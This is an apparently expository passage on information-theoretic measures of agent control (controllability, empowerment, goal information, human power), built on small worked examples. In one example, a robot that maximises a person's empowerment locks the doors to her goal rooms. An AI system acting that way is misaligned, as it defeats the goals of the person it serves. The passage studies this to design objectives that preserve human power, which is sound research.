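### Goals reached on the way

Under an opportunity window, the agent can reach several goals in one run, so the probabilities in a row of the table can add up to more than 1, and success no longer equals C plus 1/N. Suppose a circular bus line stops at the station, the museum, the library and the park, the visitor has time to ride the whole loop, and early arrival earns no bonus. If she boards the bus no matter which stop her message names, she succeeds every time. Every entry in her table is 1, so her C is zero.

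The visitor is a perfect agent for somebody who only wants her to turn up. Zero is still the right score for steering, because the message has no effect on where she goes. Under an opportunity window, C subtracts the success the agent would have had anyway. That success depends on the agent's behaviour, so a tester has to measure it and can't subtract a constant.

An agent can therefore raise its C by avoiding goals it isn't pursuing, even if this makes it less likely to reach the goal it is pursuing. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove this with an example that has four states: a start, a dead end, g₁ and g₂. The window is two steps long and γ = 1. Under the best policy, an agent pursuing g₂ goes through g₁. A policy that goes straight to g₂ lowers the agent's success but raises its C.

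To put numbers on this, suppose the direct route reaches g₂ with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to the dead end, while all other moves are certain. The agent can also stay at the start or go to the dead end when either of these is its goal. Pursuing any goal except g₂, it reaches that goal and no other. The two policies differ only in the row for g₂:

| Route to g₂ | Reaches start | Reaches dead end | Reaches g₁ | Reaches g₂ |
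|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through g₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| Direct | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | **0.9** |

An agent that goes through g₁ succeeds at all four goals, so its average success is 1. The 16 entries in its table add up to 5, which gives a mean of 0.3125 and a C of about 0.69. An agent that takes the direct route has an average success of (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.9)/4 = 0.975. The entries in its table add up to 4, which gives a mean of 0.25 and a C of 0.725. The agent that takes the direct route therefore has the higher C, even though it sometimes ends up in a dead end and the other agent never fails.

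Whether this is a defect depends on why the user wants the goal. If a courier stops at another address on the way and still delivers the parcel on time, nobody has a reason to complain. But if g₁ is a state in which the agent has set off an alarm, a user may prefer the less reliable route that avoids it. C does not distinguish harmful detours from harmless ones, so a tester using an opportunity window should report average success alongside C.

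The two measures can't drift apart without limit. The second part of Theorem 5.1 is a lower bound on success that holds for any criterion whose rewards are never negative:

average success ≥ C × N/(N − 1)

The proof again uses the mean of the whole table. The diagonal has N of the N² entries, and the others are zero or more, so the mean of the table is at least 1/N of the average success. C is therefore at most average success × (1 − 1/N), and rearranging gives the bound. The two sides are equal only if the agent never earns reward for a goal it isn't pursuing. For the direct route, the bound is 0.725 × 4/3, or about 0.967, and the actual success is 0.975. The gap is larger for the route through g₁, where the bound is about 0.917 and the actual success is 1.

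From this follows a limit on *regret*, the difference between the best possible success and the success of a given policy. Success under an opportunity window can't be higher than 1, so a policy with the highest C has

regret ≤ 1 − C* × N/(N − 1)

In the example, the direct route gives the highest possible C, so C* is 0.725 and the regret is at most about 0.033. The actual regret is 1 − 0.975 = 0.025. When C* reaches its maximum of 1 − 1/N, the bound is zero, so maximising C also maximises success. When C* is low, the bound is not very informative. On the windy platforms, where C* is 0.15, the bound is 0.80, but the actual regret is zero because there is only one move.

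For opportunity windows, the table gives a slightly stronger bound. The agent's first step always takes it to some state, and arriving on the first step earns the full reward for that state. Each row therefore adds up to at least 1, and the mean of the table is at least 1/N. Average success is then at least C + 1/N, and the regret of a policy with the highest C is at most 1 − 1/N − C*. In the example this bound is 0.025, which equals the regret of the direct route.

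### The share of available control

The ratio C/C* measures how much of the available control an agent uses. It is 0.15/0.45, or one third, for the two-action agent in the calmer environment, and 1 for the agent that always aims at its goal in the moderate wind. The two agents have the same success rate and the same C, but the ratios show that only the two-action agent has something to learn. Modirshanechi and colleagues define C and C* and prove how they are related, but don't define this ratio.

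The ratio is undefined when C* is zero and unreliable when C* is small. If C* is 0.02, for example, an error of 0.01 in measuring C changes the share by 0.5. Outside small examples, the tester usually won't know C* either. The best policy found so far gives only a lower limit on C*, and using that limit instead overstates every agent's share. The problem with detours also remains under an opportunity window. In the example with g₁ and g₂, the agent that never fails has a share of about 0.95, and the agent that takes the direct route has 1.

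Even an exact share doesn't measure how hard the control was to achieve. In a town with clear signposts to every destination, C* is high, and a visitor who can only follow signs has a share close to 1. A skilled navigator in a town without signposts may have the same share. C and C* separate what the agent does from what the environment allows, but a policy that makes full use of the environment may be easy or hard to find. To judge the difficulty, the tester has to compare agents in the same town, or remove the signposts and check which agents still reach their destinations.

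## How does goal-directed competence differ from empowerment?

Objective controllability, C*, is the best that any policy could do from a given state. Empowerment, which is 21 years older, is also an upper limit, and both describe how much influence over the future a state offers an agent. In environments without chance, a simple formula converts one into the other. When actions can fail, the two can rank the same pair of states in opposite orders.

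### The capacity of an action sequence

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for one quantity that any animal or robot would benefit from increasing, whatever its body or task. They point out that Othello players try to keep many moves available, and that money and status are useful even to someone who hasn't decided what to do with them. Their rule of thumb is "everything else being equal, keep your options open".

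To measure the options, they have the agent fix a sequence of n actions in advance, carry it out and then read its sensor. The sequence plays the part of a message, and the reading plays the part of the received signal. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

E = max I(A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ; Sₙ)

Here Sₙ is the sensor reading after n steps from a given starting state, and the maximum runs over every way of choosing among the sequences. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same reading has zero empowerment.

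Their first example is an infinite grid on which an agent can move to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay put. Moves are deterministic and the sensor shows the agent's position, so empowerment over n steps is the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach, which is 2n² + 2n + 1. Empowerment is therefore log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, for one step, 3.70 bits for two steps and 5.93 bits for five.

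Randomness in the outcomes of actions lowers empowerment. In the earlier example with four platforms, 70 per cent of jumps land as intended. If the agent uses its four actions equally often, an onlooker starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about where it will land. Knowing the action reduces this to 1.36 bits, so the empowerment is only 0.64 bits.

Using the four actions equally often is best on the platforms because they are equally reliable. *The Geometry of Empowerment* gives an example where equal use is not best. One action always leads to state 2, and the other leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. Using both equally often yields 0.31 bits, while using the unreliable action in only two fifths of trials yields slightly more, 0.32 bits.

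Empowerment depends on the agent's sensor as well as its actions. On Klyubin and colleagues' grid, a box that can't move blocks some paths and lowers five-step empowerment near it to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push raises empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent also chooses where the box ends up. But if the sensor doesn't show the pushable box, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, as if the box weren't there. C* counts complete states rather than sensor readings.

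### A formula for environments without chance

Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, K-step empowerment and the C* for exact timing at step K are related by

E = log(1 + N C*)

where N is the number of states. The proof works by counting the states that the agent can be in after exactly K steps. Let m be that number.

The action sequence determines the final state, so the mutual information in empowerment equals the entropy of the final state. This entropy is at most log m. The agent reaches log m by picking one sequence for each of the m states and using these sequences equally often, so E = log m.

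For C*, the best policy reaches m of the N goals with certainty and never reaches the others, so its average success is m/N. Under exact timing, success equals C plus 1/N, so C* = (m − 1)/N and m = 1 + N C*. Substituting this into E = log m gives E = log(1 + N C*).

Suppose an agent in the middle of a five-by-five grid has one step to move to a neighbouring cell or stay put. It can reach 5 of the 25 cells, so C* is 4/25 = 0.16 and empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner it can reach three cells, so C* is 0.08 and empowerment is 1.58 bits.

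The two measures therefore always rank states in the same order within one environment, but they may not do so between environments. If the grid had 100 cells, the agent in the middle would still have 2.32 bits of empowerment, but its C* would fall to 0.04. An agent with 9 cells within reach on the large grid has more empowerment than one with 5 within reach on the small grid (3.17 bits against 2.32), but only half the C*. This is because empowerment depends only on what is within reach, while C* also depends on the goals that the agent can't reach, since a tester may ask for any of them.

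The same difference explains why *goal information*, the mutual information between the goal that the agent receives and the state it reaches, can stay below empowerment. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that goal information can never exceed empowerment in a deterministic environment. The goal can influence the final state only through the agent's actions, and empowerment is the most information that actions can transmit to that state.

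Their example of a gap between the two measures has three states: a start, g₁ and g₂. The agent has one step and two actions, one leading to g₁ and the other to g₂. Empowerment is 1 bit, which requires using the two actions equally often. However, the tester draws the goal from all three states, and in a third of trials the goal is the start, which the agent can't reach because both actions move it away. If it always goes to g₁ in these trials, it ends up at g₁ two thirds of the time and the goal information is about 0.92 bits. If it tosses a coin instead, the goal information falls to 0.67 bits, because the coin adds uncertainty unrelated to the goal. No policy can reach 1 bit, because the tester, not the agent, decides how often each goal comes up.

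### When actions can fail

Suppose an agent can start in either of two places, and a tester may name any of four platforms as its goal. From the first place, the agent can reach platforms 1 and 2 with certainty but cannot reach the other two. From the second, it can aim for any of the four, but reaches the chosen one only 70 per cent of the time, as before.

| Starting place | Best average success | C* | Empowerment |
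|---|---|---|---|
| Two certain routes | 0.50 | 0.25 | **1 bit** |
| Four unreliable routes | **0.70** | **0.45** | 0.64 bits |

A user who wants the agent to go to a platform of the user's choice should prefer the second place, while someone who wants to send signals through the agent's movements should prefer the first. The first place's two certain routes can convey one yes-or-no answer without error. With the second place's four unreliable routes, an onlooker who sees the agent on platform 2 can be only 70 per cent sure that it aimed there, because it may have aimed for any of the other three.

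The two measures rank the places differently over a wide range of success rates. Suppose the failures of the four routes are spread evenly over the other three platforms. The four routes then match the two certain ones on C* if they work half the time, but on empowerment only if they work about 81 per cent of the time. Between these rates, C* is higher for the place with four routes, and empowerment is higher for the place with two.

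Both measures can be read as ways of counting actions. For a single step, Modirshanechi and colleagues split N C* into one contribution from each of the N actions. To find an action's contribution, we take the states that it reaches more reliably than any other action does, add up its advantage over every action, counting its advantage over itself as zero, and divide by N. On the platforms, each action has an advantage of 0.6 over the three others, so it contributes 1.8/4 = 0.45. The four contributions add up to 1.8, and dividing by N gives a C* of 0.45.

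If a fault makes the fourth action a copy of the first, the copy contributes nothing. The first action's contribution falls from 0.45 to 0.30 because it no longer has an advantage over the fourth, and the other two actions still contribute 0.45 each. C* falls to 1.2/4 = 0.30. Having many actions that do the same thing therefore does not raise an agent's C*.

1 + N C* is the number of effectively distinct actions, and its empowerment counterpart is 2^E. On the platforms, 1 + N C* is 2.8, while 2^E is only about 1.6.

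### Plans and reactions

In the original definition of empowerment, the agent chooses all its actions before it starts, whereas a goal-conditioned policy can choose each action based on the agent's current state. On the slippery four-cell floor, this makes a clear difference after only two steps.

An agent that looks before its second move gets from A to D at step 2 with probability 0.9, as calculated earlier. The fixed plan "across, then vertically" succeeds with probability 0.82, because it works only if neither move slips or both do. The figures for returning to A are the same.

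An agent restricted to fixed plans therefore has a two-step empowerment of 0.32 bits. If the agent can choose between reactive policies, its choice can carry 0.53 bits. C* always allows reactions, and here it is 0.20. An agent with only fixed plans could not get above 0.16. Reactions are also why the limit on goal information requires a deterministic environment. On the slippery floor, a reactive agent can reveal 0.53 bits about its goal, more than the 0.32 bits of empowerment under the original definition.

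When an agent can react to what it observes, the mutual information between its actions and its observations isn't enough to measure its control, because mutual information has no direction. Suppose a lamp comes on at random half the time, and the agent presses a disconnected button whenever it sees the light. The agent's actions and observations share 1 bit of information, all of which has gone from the lamp to the agent.

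*Directed information*, which James Massey introduced in 1990, separates the two directions. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, write it for actions A and observations O as

I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁)

The sum runs over the time steps i. Each term measures how much the actions so far help predict the next observation when all earlier observations are already known. For the agent with the useless button, every term is zero. The missing bit is explained by a conservation law, under which the directed information from actions to observations plus the directed information from observations to actions equals the total mutual information.

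In a 2011 thesis, Philippe Capdepuy used directed information to define empowerment for agents that react. As Abel and colleagues describe it, his version takes the maximum of I(A → O) over all the ways the agent could respond to what it observes. It also counts influence on every observation along the way, while the 2005 version counts only influence on the last. On a dry four-cell floor, an agent in cell A can move first to B or C and then to A or D. Its two-step empowerment is 1 bit by the 2005 definition and 2 bits by Capdepuy's.

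*The Geometry of Empowerment* handles reactions differently, by having the agent pick a label at the start and keep it for the whole run. Each label selects a *skill*, which is a complete reactive policy, and the measure is the mutual information between the label and a later state. Ordinary mutual information is enough because the agent picks the label before the environment can influence the choice. The later state is the one reached when an examiner stops the run at random, as with a persistent goal, except that the examiner may stop it before the first step.

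This timing changes the numbers. Suppose an agent can take any of four routes, each of which is certain to lead to a different place, where the agent then stays. The 2005 definition gives 2 bits. With random stopping, the figure is γ × 2 bits. When γ = 0.5, that is 1 bit, because half the time the examiner finds the agent still at the start.

### The hiker on the peak

*The Geometry of Empowerment* uses the example of a trained hiker to separate two quantities that researchers often call by the same name. The hiker could climb to a peak where many trails begin and stay there, which gives her many options but uses none of them. Or she could set off from the peak down whichever trail she chooses, which uses up those options.

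*Potential empowerment* is the most information that any set of skills could carry from a given state, so the hiker has high potential empowerment on the peak even if she never leaves. *Effective empowerment* is the information that one particular set of skills carries when the agent picks skill labels uniformly. A beginner who wanders down the same path whatever she decides at the top has zero effective empowerment there, although her potential empowerment is high. Capdepuy drew this distinction in his thesis, using "actualized" instead of "effective", and Klyubin and colleagues had already noted that what an agent could change differs from what it does change.

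An agent rewarded at every step for its potential empowerment climbs to the peak, whereas one that maximises effective empowerment learns a separate route down for each label. According to *The Geometry of Empowerment*, most modern methods for learning skills take the second approach, although the stated aim of some is empowerment.

The climber shows that an agent can have high empowerment without goal-directed competence. Suppose we send her messages that name a hut, a lake and a village, and she responds to each by climbing to the peak and staying there. She is well placed to go anywhere, but her goal sensitivity is zero because the message makes no difference to where she goes. Now suppose another hiker, at the bottom of a gorge with only two exits, leaves by whichever exit we name. Her potential empowerment is low, but she uses all the control available to her.

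Effective empowerment is closer to goal sensitivity, since both depend on what the agent does. But a label doesn't have to specify a destination, so effective empowerment doesn't measure whether the agent went to the right place.

### Empowerment as a radius

Researchers had long suspected that places with high empowerment are central in some sense. In a ten-by-ten maze, Klyubin and colleagues found that ten-step empowerment tended to be higher in cells with a shorter average distance to all the others. They had no proof of a general connection, and they expected the correlation to fail in other settings. If the maze contained a predator, for instance, a cell near it might be close to the other cells on average but give the agent little control, because the predator could kill the agent and a dead agent's actions all have the same effect.

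*The Geometry of Empowerment* proves a connection that also holds when outcomes involve chance. It concerns distances between probability distributions, not physical distances. Each policy gives the agent some probability of being in each state when the examiner stops the run. With three states, we can draw every such distribution as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty of one state. The distributions that the agent's policies can produce from a given start fill a region of the triangle. This region is more spread out for starts that offer more control.

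The distance in question is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log₂ [p(s)/q(s)]

which measures how strongly, on average, a state drawn from p tells us that it didn't come from q. The theorem is that potential empowerment equals the radius of the region:

E = min over q of the max over p of D(p‖q)

Empowerment is the distance from a centre q to the farthest reachable distribution p, with q chosen to make that distance as small as possible. The best skills all lie at this distance from q, at corners of the region of reachable distributions. A policy that tosses a coin to choose between two routes lies between their points, so it is never one of the best skills.

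We can check the formula on one move across the slippery floor from A, assuming the run doesn't stop first. One action leads to B with probability 0.9 and to C with probability 0.1, and the other reverses these probabilities. By symmetry, the centre gives B and C a probability of 0.5 each. The distance from either action to the centre is 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2 = 0.53 bits, which is the capacity calculated earlier.

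The radius formula also lets us extend the link with C* to environments with chance. For exact timing, let u(s) be the highest probability with which any policy can be in state s at step K. These probabilities add up to 1 + N C*. If we divide each of them by this total, we get a distribution that can serve as q. No policy's p(s) is higher than u(s), so no reachable distribution is farther from this q than log(1 + N C*). The true centre is at least as good, and therefore

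E ≤ log(1 + N C*)

This holds for fixed plans and for choices between reactive policies. In deterministic environments the two sides are equal, as Modirshanechi and colleagues proved. On the platforms with 70 per cent reliability, the limit on empowerment is log₂ 2.8, or 1.49 bits, well above the actual 0.64 bits. A state with a C* of zero therefore has no empowerment either, but a high C* doesn't guarantee high empowerment.

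### Doorways and keys

A second result in *The Geometry of Empowerment* describes potential empowerment in terms of search. Suppose we keep restarting an agent from the same place until a run ends in a particular state. If the agent picks a skill at random for every run, the average number of runs is 1 divided by the overall probability of ending in that state. If it uses the same skill every time, the average is 1 divided by the probability of ending there with that skill. Potential empowerment is the average reduction in the logarithm of this number, from the first case to the second, for the best set of skills.

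With four perfectly reliable routes, and again no stop before the first step, reaching a given destination takes four runs on average with random choices and one with the right skill. The reduction is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. On the slippery floor, committing to the move across cuts the average number of runs needed to reach B from 2 to 1.11. When that move slips to C, the reduction is negative, because ending in C again would take ten runs on average with the same skill but only two with random choices. Weighting the log₂ reductions for the two cases by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.53 bits again.

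The result counts runs, not steps, so it doesn't directly show how much time a skill saves within a run. In a variant of the measure that comes closer to showing this, the agent picks each new skill in the state where its last one ended, and empowerment equals the reduction in a *temporal distance*, a measure of how long it takes to get from one state to another.

The paper presents the search result as an explanation of why bottlenecks, such as doorways, have high empowerment. The algebra alone doesn't show where empowerment is highest, and the evidence for doorways comes from small simulations. In an open grid, the centre has the highest potential empowerment. The researchers also built walls across an eight-by-eight grid, leaving a narrow opening. With γ = 0.5, where runs last only a step or two, empowerment was high in the doorway and in the middle of the space on each side. With γ =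 0.95, where runs last about twenty steps, it followed the position of the door. From a doorway, going left or right determines which half of the grid the agent will be in for a long time.

In another simulation, the agent started at the bottom of a hallway in a five-by-five grid. A key lay at the top, and the agent needed it to enter the areas on either side. An agent that sought potential empowerment went up the hallway, picked up the key and returned to the central cell. The centre is the best place only for an agent that holds the key, because being there with the key and being there without it are different states with different futures. The key raises empowerment for much the same reason as the pushable box did in 2005.

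Both grids were deterministic. The researchers estimated empowerment from policies found by random search, using 500 or 1,000 search directions for each starting state. This search may miss some policies, so the estimates are lower bounds.

Suppose an agent fetches the key without being asked. If a goal arrives later with a tight deadline, the agent can reach more places in time than it could without the key, so its C* at that moment is higher. Goal sensitivity doesn't measure this preparation, because the tester begins the test in a given state and scores only what happens after the agent receives its goal. An agent may be good at getting into promising positions and poor at following instructions, or the reverse.

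### How far observations shape the agent

Empowerment measures an agent's influence on its environment. Abel and colleagues define *plasticity* as influence in the other direction, measured by the directed information from the agent's observations to its actions. It is zero for an agent that always does the same thing or follows a fixed plan. Swapping the roles of agent and environment swaps the two definitions, so an agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment. When Alice and Bob play poker, for example, Alice's influence on Bob equals Bob's responsiveness to Alice.

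Their main theorem shows a tradeoff between an agent's empowerment and its plasticity. Over the same stretches of actions and observations, the two can't add up to more than a fixed limit, which depends on how long the stretches are and how many different actions and observations are possible. In some environments, one of the two can reach the limit, and the other is then zero.

Connecting the agent's button to a bell shows why. If the agent presses the button whenever the lamp comes on, its press carries 1 bit from the lamp. The press rings the bell, but anyone who saw the lamp could have predicted the ring, so the directed information from action to bell is zero. If the agent ignores the lamp and tosses a coin to decide whether to press, the bell carries 1 bit about its choice, but the agent's plasticity is zero. A single press can carry only 1 bit, which comes from either the lamp or the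 agent.

Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. At one end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse receives the most new information. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely. In the rooms between, the lever works some of the time, and the mouse gives up some new information for more control as it moves toward the room where the lever always works.

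An agent can keep paying attention and still gain control. On the slippery floor, the agent that looked before its second move had more influence on where it finished than the agent that followed a plan. Looking and reacting is plasticity, and in that case it increased the agent's control. The theorem limits the sum of the two quantities, so an agent well below the limit can increase both.

The definition also has the odd consequence that every agent in a deterministic environment has zero plasticity, even one that reacts to everything it sees, because its observations could not have turned out differently given its actions. Abel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that measuring the influence of observations on an agent's memory or beliefs, instead of on its actions, would avoid it.

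For an agent that takes orders, the order is an observation. If the tester draws the goal at random, goal sensitivity can be above zero only if the order affects the agent's actions and those actions affect the state the tester scores. The first link is plasticity and the second is empowerment. The bus passenger lacks the first, and an agent on platforms where a strong wind scatters every jump lacks the second. The two needn't compete, because the limit applies only when both are measured over the same stretches of time, and here the order comes before the actions and the scored state comes after them.

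## Is an agent competent if an observer can tell its goals apart?

If an agent's goal affects its actions, and its actions affect its future state, an observer who sees only that state can learn something about the goal. *Goal information* measures how much the observer can learn. It is the mutual information I(G; S′) between the goal G, which the tester draws at random, and the state S′ that the tester scores. S′ is the agent's state at step K with exact timing, or the discounted future state with a persistent goal.

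Modirshanechi and colleagues treat goal-reaching as a communication problem. The goal is the message, and the receiver sees only S′, the state the agent reaches. The receiver's simplest guess is that the goal was S′ itself. This guess is right exactly when the agent succeeds, so its error rate is 1 minus the agent's average success. Information theory relates this error rate to the number of bits S′ carries about the goal, so it also relates the agent's success to that information.

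### From errors to bits

*Fano's inequality* limits H(G | S′), the receiver's remaining uncertainty about the goal. If the receiver guesses wrongly with probability e,

H(G | S′) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(N − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. To see why, imagine that a helper supplies what the receiver is missing. The helper first reveals whether the guess was right, which takes at most h(e) bits on average. If it was wrong, the helper also reveals which of the N − 1 other goals was the true one. This takes at most log₂(N − 1) bits, and happens only in a fraction e of cases.

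The agent on the four platforms lands where it aims 70 per cent of the time, so e is 0.3. The remaining uncertainty is at most 0.881 + 0.3 × 1.585 = 1.357 bits. The receiver starts with 2 bits of uncertainty, so the goal information is at least 0.643 bits. For this agent it is exactly 0.643 bits, because the agent's misses are spread evenly, so the other three goals are equally likely whenever the literal guess is wrong.

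The *reverse Fano inequality* limits how certain the receiver can be at a given success rate. Certainty is highest when the doubtful cases involve as few candidates as possible. At a success rate of 0.7, the most certain receiver knows the goal 40 per cent of the time and chooses between two equally likely goals the other 60 per cent. The guess is then right with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.6 bits, so goal information can be at most 1.4 bits.

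Theorem 6.1 of Modirshanechi and colleagues combines the two limits for exact timing and persistent goals. Let x = C + 1/N, which equals average success under these criteria. The lower bound is

I(G; S′) ≥ log₂ N − h(x) − (1 − x) log₂(N − 1)

and the upper bound, for consistent policies only, is

I(G; S′) ≤ log₂ N − w log₂ k − (1 − w) log₂(k + 1)

Here k is 1/x rounded down to a whole number, and w = k[(k + 1)x − 1] is the share of cases that leave k equally likely candidates instead of k + 1. With four goals, the bounds are as follows:

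| Average success | C | Least goal information | Most goal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.08 bits | 0.65 bits |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.21 bits | 1.00 bit |
| 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.64 bits | 1.40 bits |
| 1.00 | 0.75 | 2.00 bits | 2.00 bits |

For a consistent policy, goal information is zero exactly when C is zero, and reaches its maximum exactly when C does. Between these extremes, the two measures can rank agents differently, even when both agents' policies are consistent. Suppose one agent has two perfectly reliable routes, one to platform 1 and one to platform 2. It takes the first when its goal is 1 or 3 and the second when its goal is 2 or 4. It succeeds only half the time, but its goal information is 1 bit. The agent with four unreliable actions succeeds 70 per cent of the time but has only 0.643 bits.

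### Every goal leads to the wrong platform

Without consistency, goal information can be high even when success is very low. The earlier agent that mixed up every goal aimed one platform too high or, for goal 4, at platform 1. It had a success rate of 0.10 and a C of −0.15, but its goal information is 0.643 bits because each goal leads mainly to a different wrong platform. A receiver who knows about the mix-up can correct for it and identify the goal 70 per cent of the time.

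The lower bound still holds for this agent, but the upper bound doesn't, because the reverse Fano inequality applies only to the best possible guess and the literal guess here is a poor one. The upper bound's formula would give about −1.3 bits, which is impossible.

When all goals are equally likely, the best guess after seeing the agent on platform 2 is whichever goal most often brings it there. In the table of results, this is the row with the largest entry in the column for platform 2. Consistency requires the largest entry in every column to be on the diagonal, so for a consistent policy, no guess is better than assuming the agent's goal is the platform it reached. The mixed-up agent breaks this condition because it lands on platform 2 with probability 0.7 when its goal is 1, but only 0.1 when its goal is 2.

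If a tester knows that a policy is consistent, goal information also gives a lower bound on its success rate. With four goals, 1 bit guarantees a success rate of at least 0.50. However, the tester can establish consistency only by checking which goals lead to which states, and those checks already show how often the agent succeeds. Somebody who knows only that an agent's behaviour differs from goal to goal can't conclude that the agent is competent.

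### When one run reaches several goals

Under an opportunity window, a single state doesn't show everything that the agent achieved. Modirshanechi and colleagues therefore let the receiver see a list, F, with one entry for every state. The entry is the discounted reward for first arriving there, or zero if the agent didn't arrive in time. They prove that

I(G; F) ≥ 2C²

in nats. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which says that two behaviours can't differ much in average reward unless their distributions differ enough to be told apart.

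In the earlier example where an agent could reach g₂ directly or through g₁, the direct route had a C of 0.725. This guarantees that the route conveys at least 1.52 bits (1.05 nats) about the agent's goal, and it actually conveys 1.88 bits. The route through g₁ has a lower C of 0.69 but conveys the full 2 bits, because the receiver can distinguish a visit to g₁ alone from a visit to both.

No similar upper bound holds in general, even for consistent policies. Suppose the only goals are the museum and the library, and early arrival earns no bonus. A visitor sent to the museum tosses a coin to decide whether to visit both places or neither. If she is sent to the library, she visits only one of the two places, chosen by a coin toss. She visits each place half the time whichever message she receives, so C is zero, but an observer can tell which message she received by counting her visits.

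Modirshanechi and colleagues derive an upper bound under three extra assumptions, one of which limits how much information such combinations of visits can carry. They do not settle which record of behaviour best matches an opportunity window.

### Individual power

Goal information does not measure whether the agent reached the right state. Heitzig and Potham (2026) start from that question in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They want to measure a person's power so that an AI system can protect it, and they object that empowerment has no clear interpretation in terms of reaching goals.

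A goal, in their theory, is a set of states in which the person would have what she wants. *Attainment*, written a(g), is the discounted probability that she would achieve goal g if she pursued it. It is 1 if she is already there and 0 if the interaction has ended without success. Otherwise, it is a discount factor times the average attainment in the next state. The calculation uses a model of how the person behaves, including her mistakes. *Individual power* combines attainment across all the goals she might have:

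power = log₂ Σ a(g)^ζ

If she can achieve any of k goals with certainty, her power is log₂ k bits.

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms. One is that delaying every goal equally should not change which situation gives more power. Raising attainment to an exponent satisfies this, because a common discount then multiplies the whole sum by a constant. Another is that the powers from two unconnected situations should sum, which leads to the logarithm.

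The exponent ζ expresses a preference for reliability. Suppose one person has a 50 per cent chance of achieving either of two goals, and another can achieve one goal with certainty but never the other. With ζ = 1 they have equal power. One of the axioms requires the second person to have more, so ζ must be greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham consider 2 the natural choice.

This choice can decide which situation counts as better. Compare again two certain routes with four routes that work 70 per cent of the time, and count only where the person lands after one move:

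| Starting place | Power with ζ = 1 | Power with ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two certain routes | 1 bit | **1 bit** |
| Four unreliable routes | **1.49 bits** | 0.97 bits |

The ranking changes at an exponent of about 1.94. If ζ = 1 and the person always chooses the best action, the sum in the formula is 1 + N C*, so power and C* rank the two places in the same order. Heitzig and Potham prove that power is never less than empowerment in this one-step case. This no longer holds if the person makes mistakes, because empowerment doesn't account for them.

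### A chain of four quantities

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, connect attainment to empowerment through goal information, which they call goal revelation. Their onlooker sees the whole trajectory, not just one state. They prove that

floor from attainment ≤ goal information ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

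The directed information runs from the person's actions to the trajectory, and empowerment is its maximum, as in Capdepuy's version.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive the floor from Fano's inequality by replacing the success rate with 2^power/N, which is never higher than the average success. For the four unreliable routes with ζ = 1, this ratio is 2.8/4 = 0.7, and the floor is again 0.643 bits. With ζ = 2, the ratio is 0.49 and the floor falls to 0.19 bits, so a stronger preference for reliability gives a weaker guarantee. The floor also requires that no trajectory satisfy two goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ensure this by counting only the first goal that the person reaches. For goals that overlap, they derive another floor, which testers can estimate from logs.

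The second inequality holds because the goal can influence the trajectory only through the person's actions. The gap between the two quantities is influence that the goal doesn't explain, such as the effects of random choices. The third inequality holds because empowerment is a maximum over ways of acting that include the person's actual behaviour.

The earlier example with three equally likely goals, one of them out of reach, separates all four quantities. The agent can go to g₁ or g₂, and has to do something when its goal is the start:

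| When the goal is out of reach | Floor | Goal information | Directed information | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to g₁ | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

The coin raises directed information to its maximum but lowers goal information. The two are equal for an agent that never acts at random.

According to the paper's statement on AI use, the language model Claude did the derivations and wrote the code, and the authors take responsibility for the results. The main inequalities are based on established theorems by Fano and Massey, and the examples are small enough to check by hand.

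### Influence without attainment

None of the guarantees holds in reverse. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this for empowerment using the example of a person in a hall who wants to enter one of four rooms. The hall also has seven switches, unrelated to any of her goals. She has three steps, and a robot decides whether the doors or the switches will work.

If the switches work and the doors are locked, she can flip any of the seven switches or wait at each of the three steps. This gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 trajectories, or 9 bits of empowerment. But she can't enter any room, and her attempts have no effect, so attainment and goal information are both zero. If the doors work instead, she can enter one of four rooms at any of the three steps, or never enter one. These 13 trajectories give 3.70 bits of empowerment, but she can reach every goal with certainty and her goal information is 2 bits.

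A robot that maximises her empowerment therefore locks the doors. Adding switches or steps widens the gap without limit. She might use the switches to signal which room she wants, but with four goals the signal can carry at most 2 bits.

Goal information doesn't guarantee attainment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this with a two-goal interface that delivers the chosen outcome 90 per cent of the time and otherwise fails in a way that looks the same for both goals. Goal information is 0.9 bits. If somebody swaps the connections, each choice delivers the other goal's outcome. Goal information stays at 0.9 bits, but attainment falls from 0.9 to zero for both goals and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to zero. The swapped interface has the same fault as the agent that aims one platform too high.

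They conclude that no function of goal information can guarantee any attainment. This doesn't contradict Theorem 6.1, whose upper bound assumes consistency. The swapped interface is inconsistent, because the person reaches each goal only when she is pursuing the other.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues report that Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) had already met this problem in assistive interfaces, where shuffling the keys doesn't change how much information commands carry about next states. Reddy and colleagues added a second information term, assuming that people give noisier commands when an interface is unintuitive. Measuring attainment doesn't need this assumption, because shuffling the keys lowers attainment directly.

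### Two reasons why goals stay hidden

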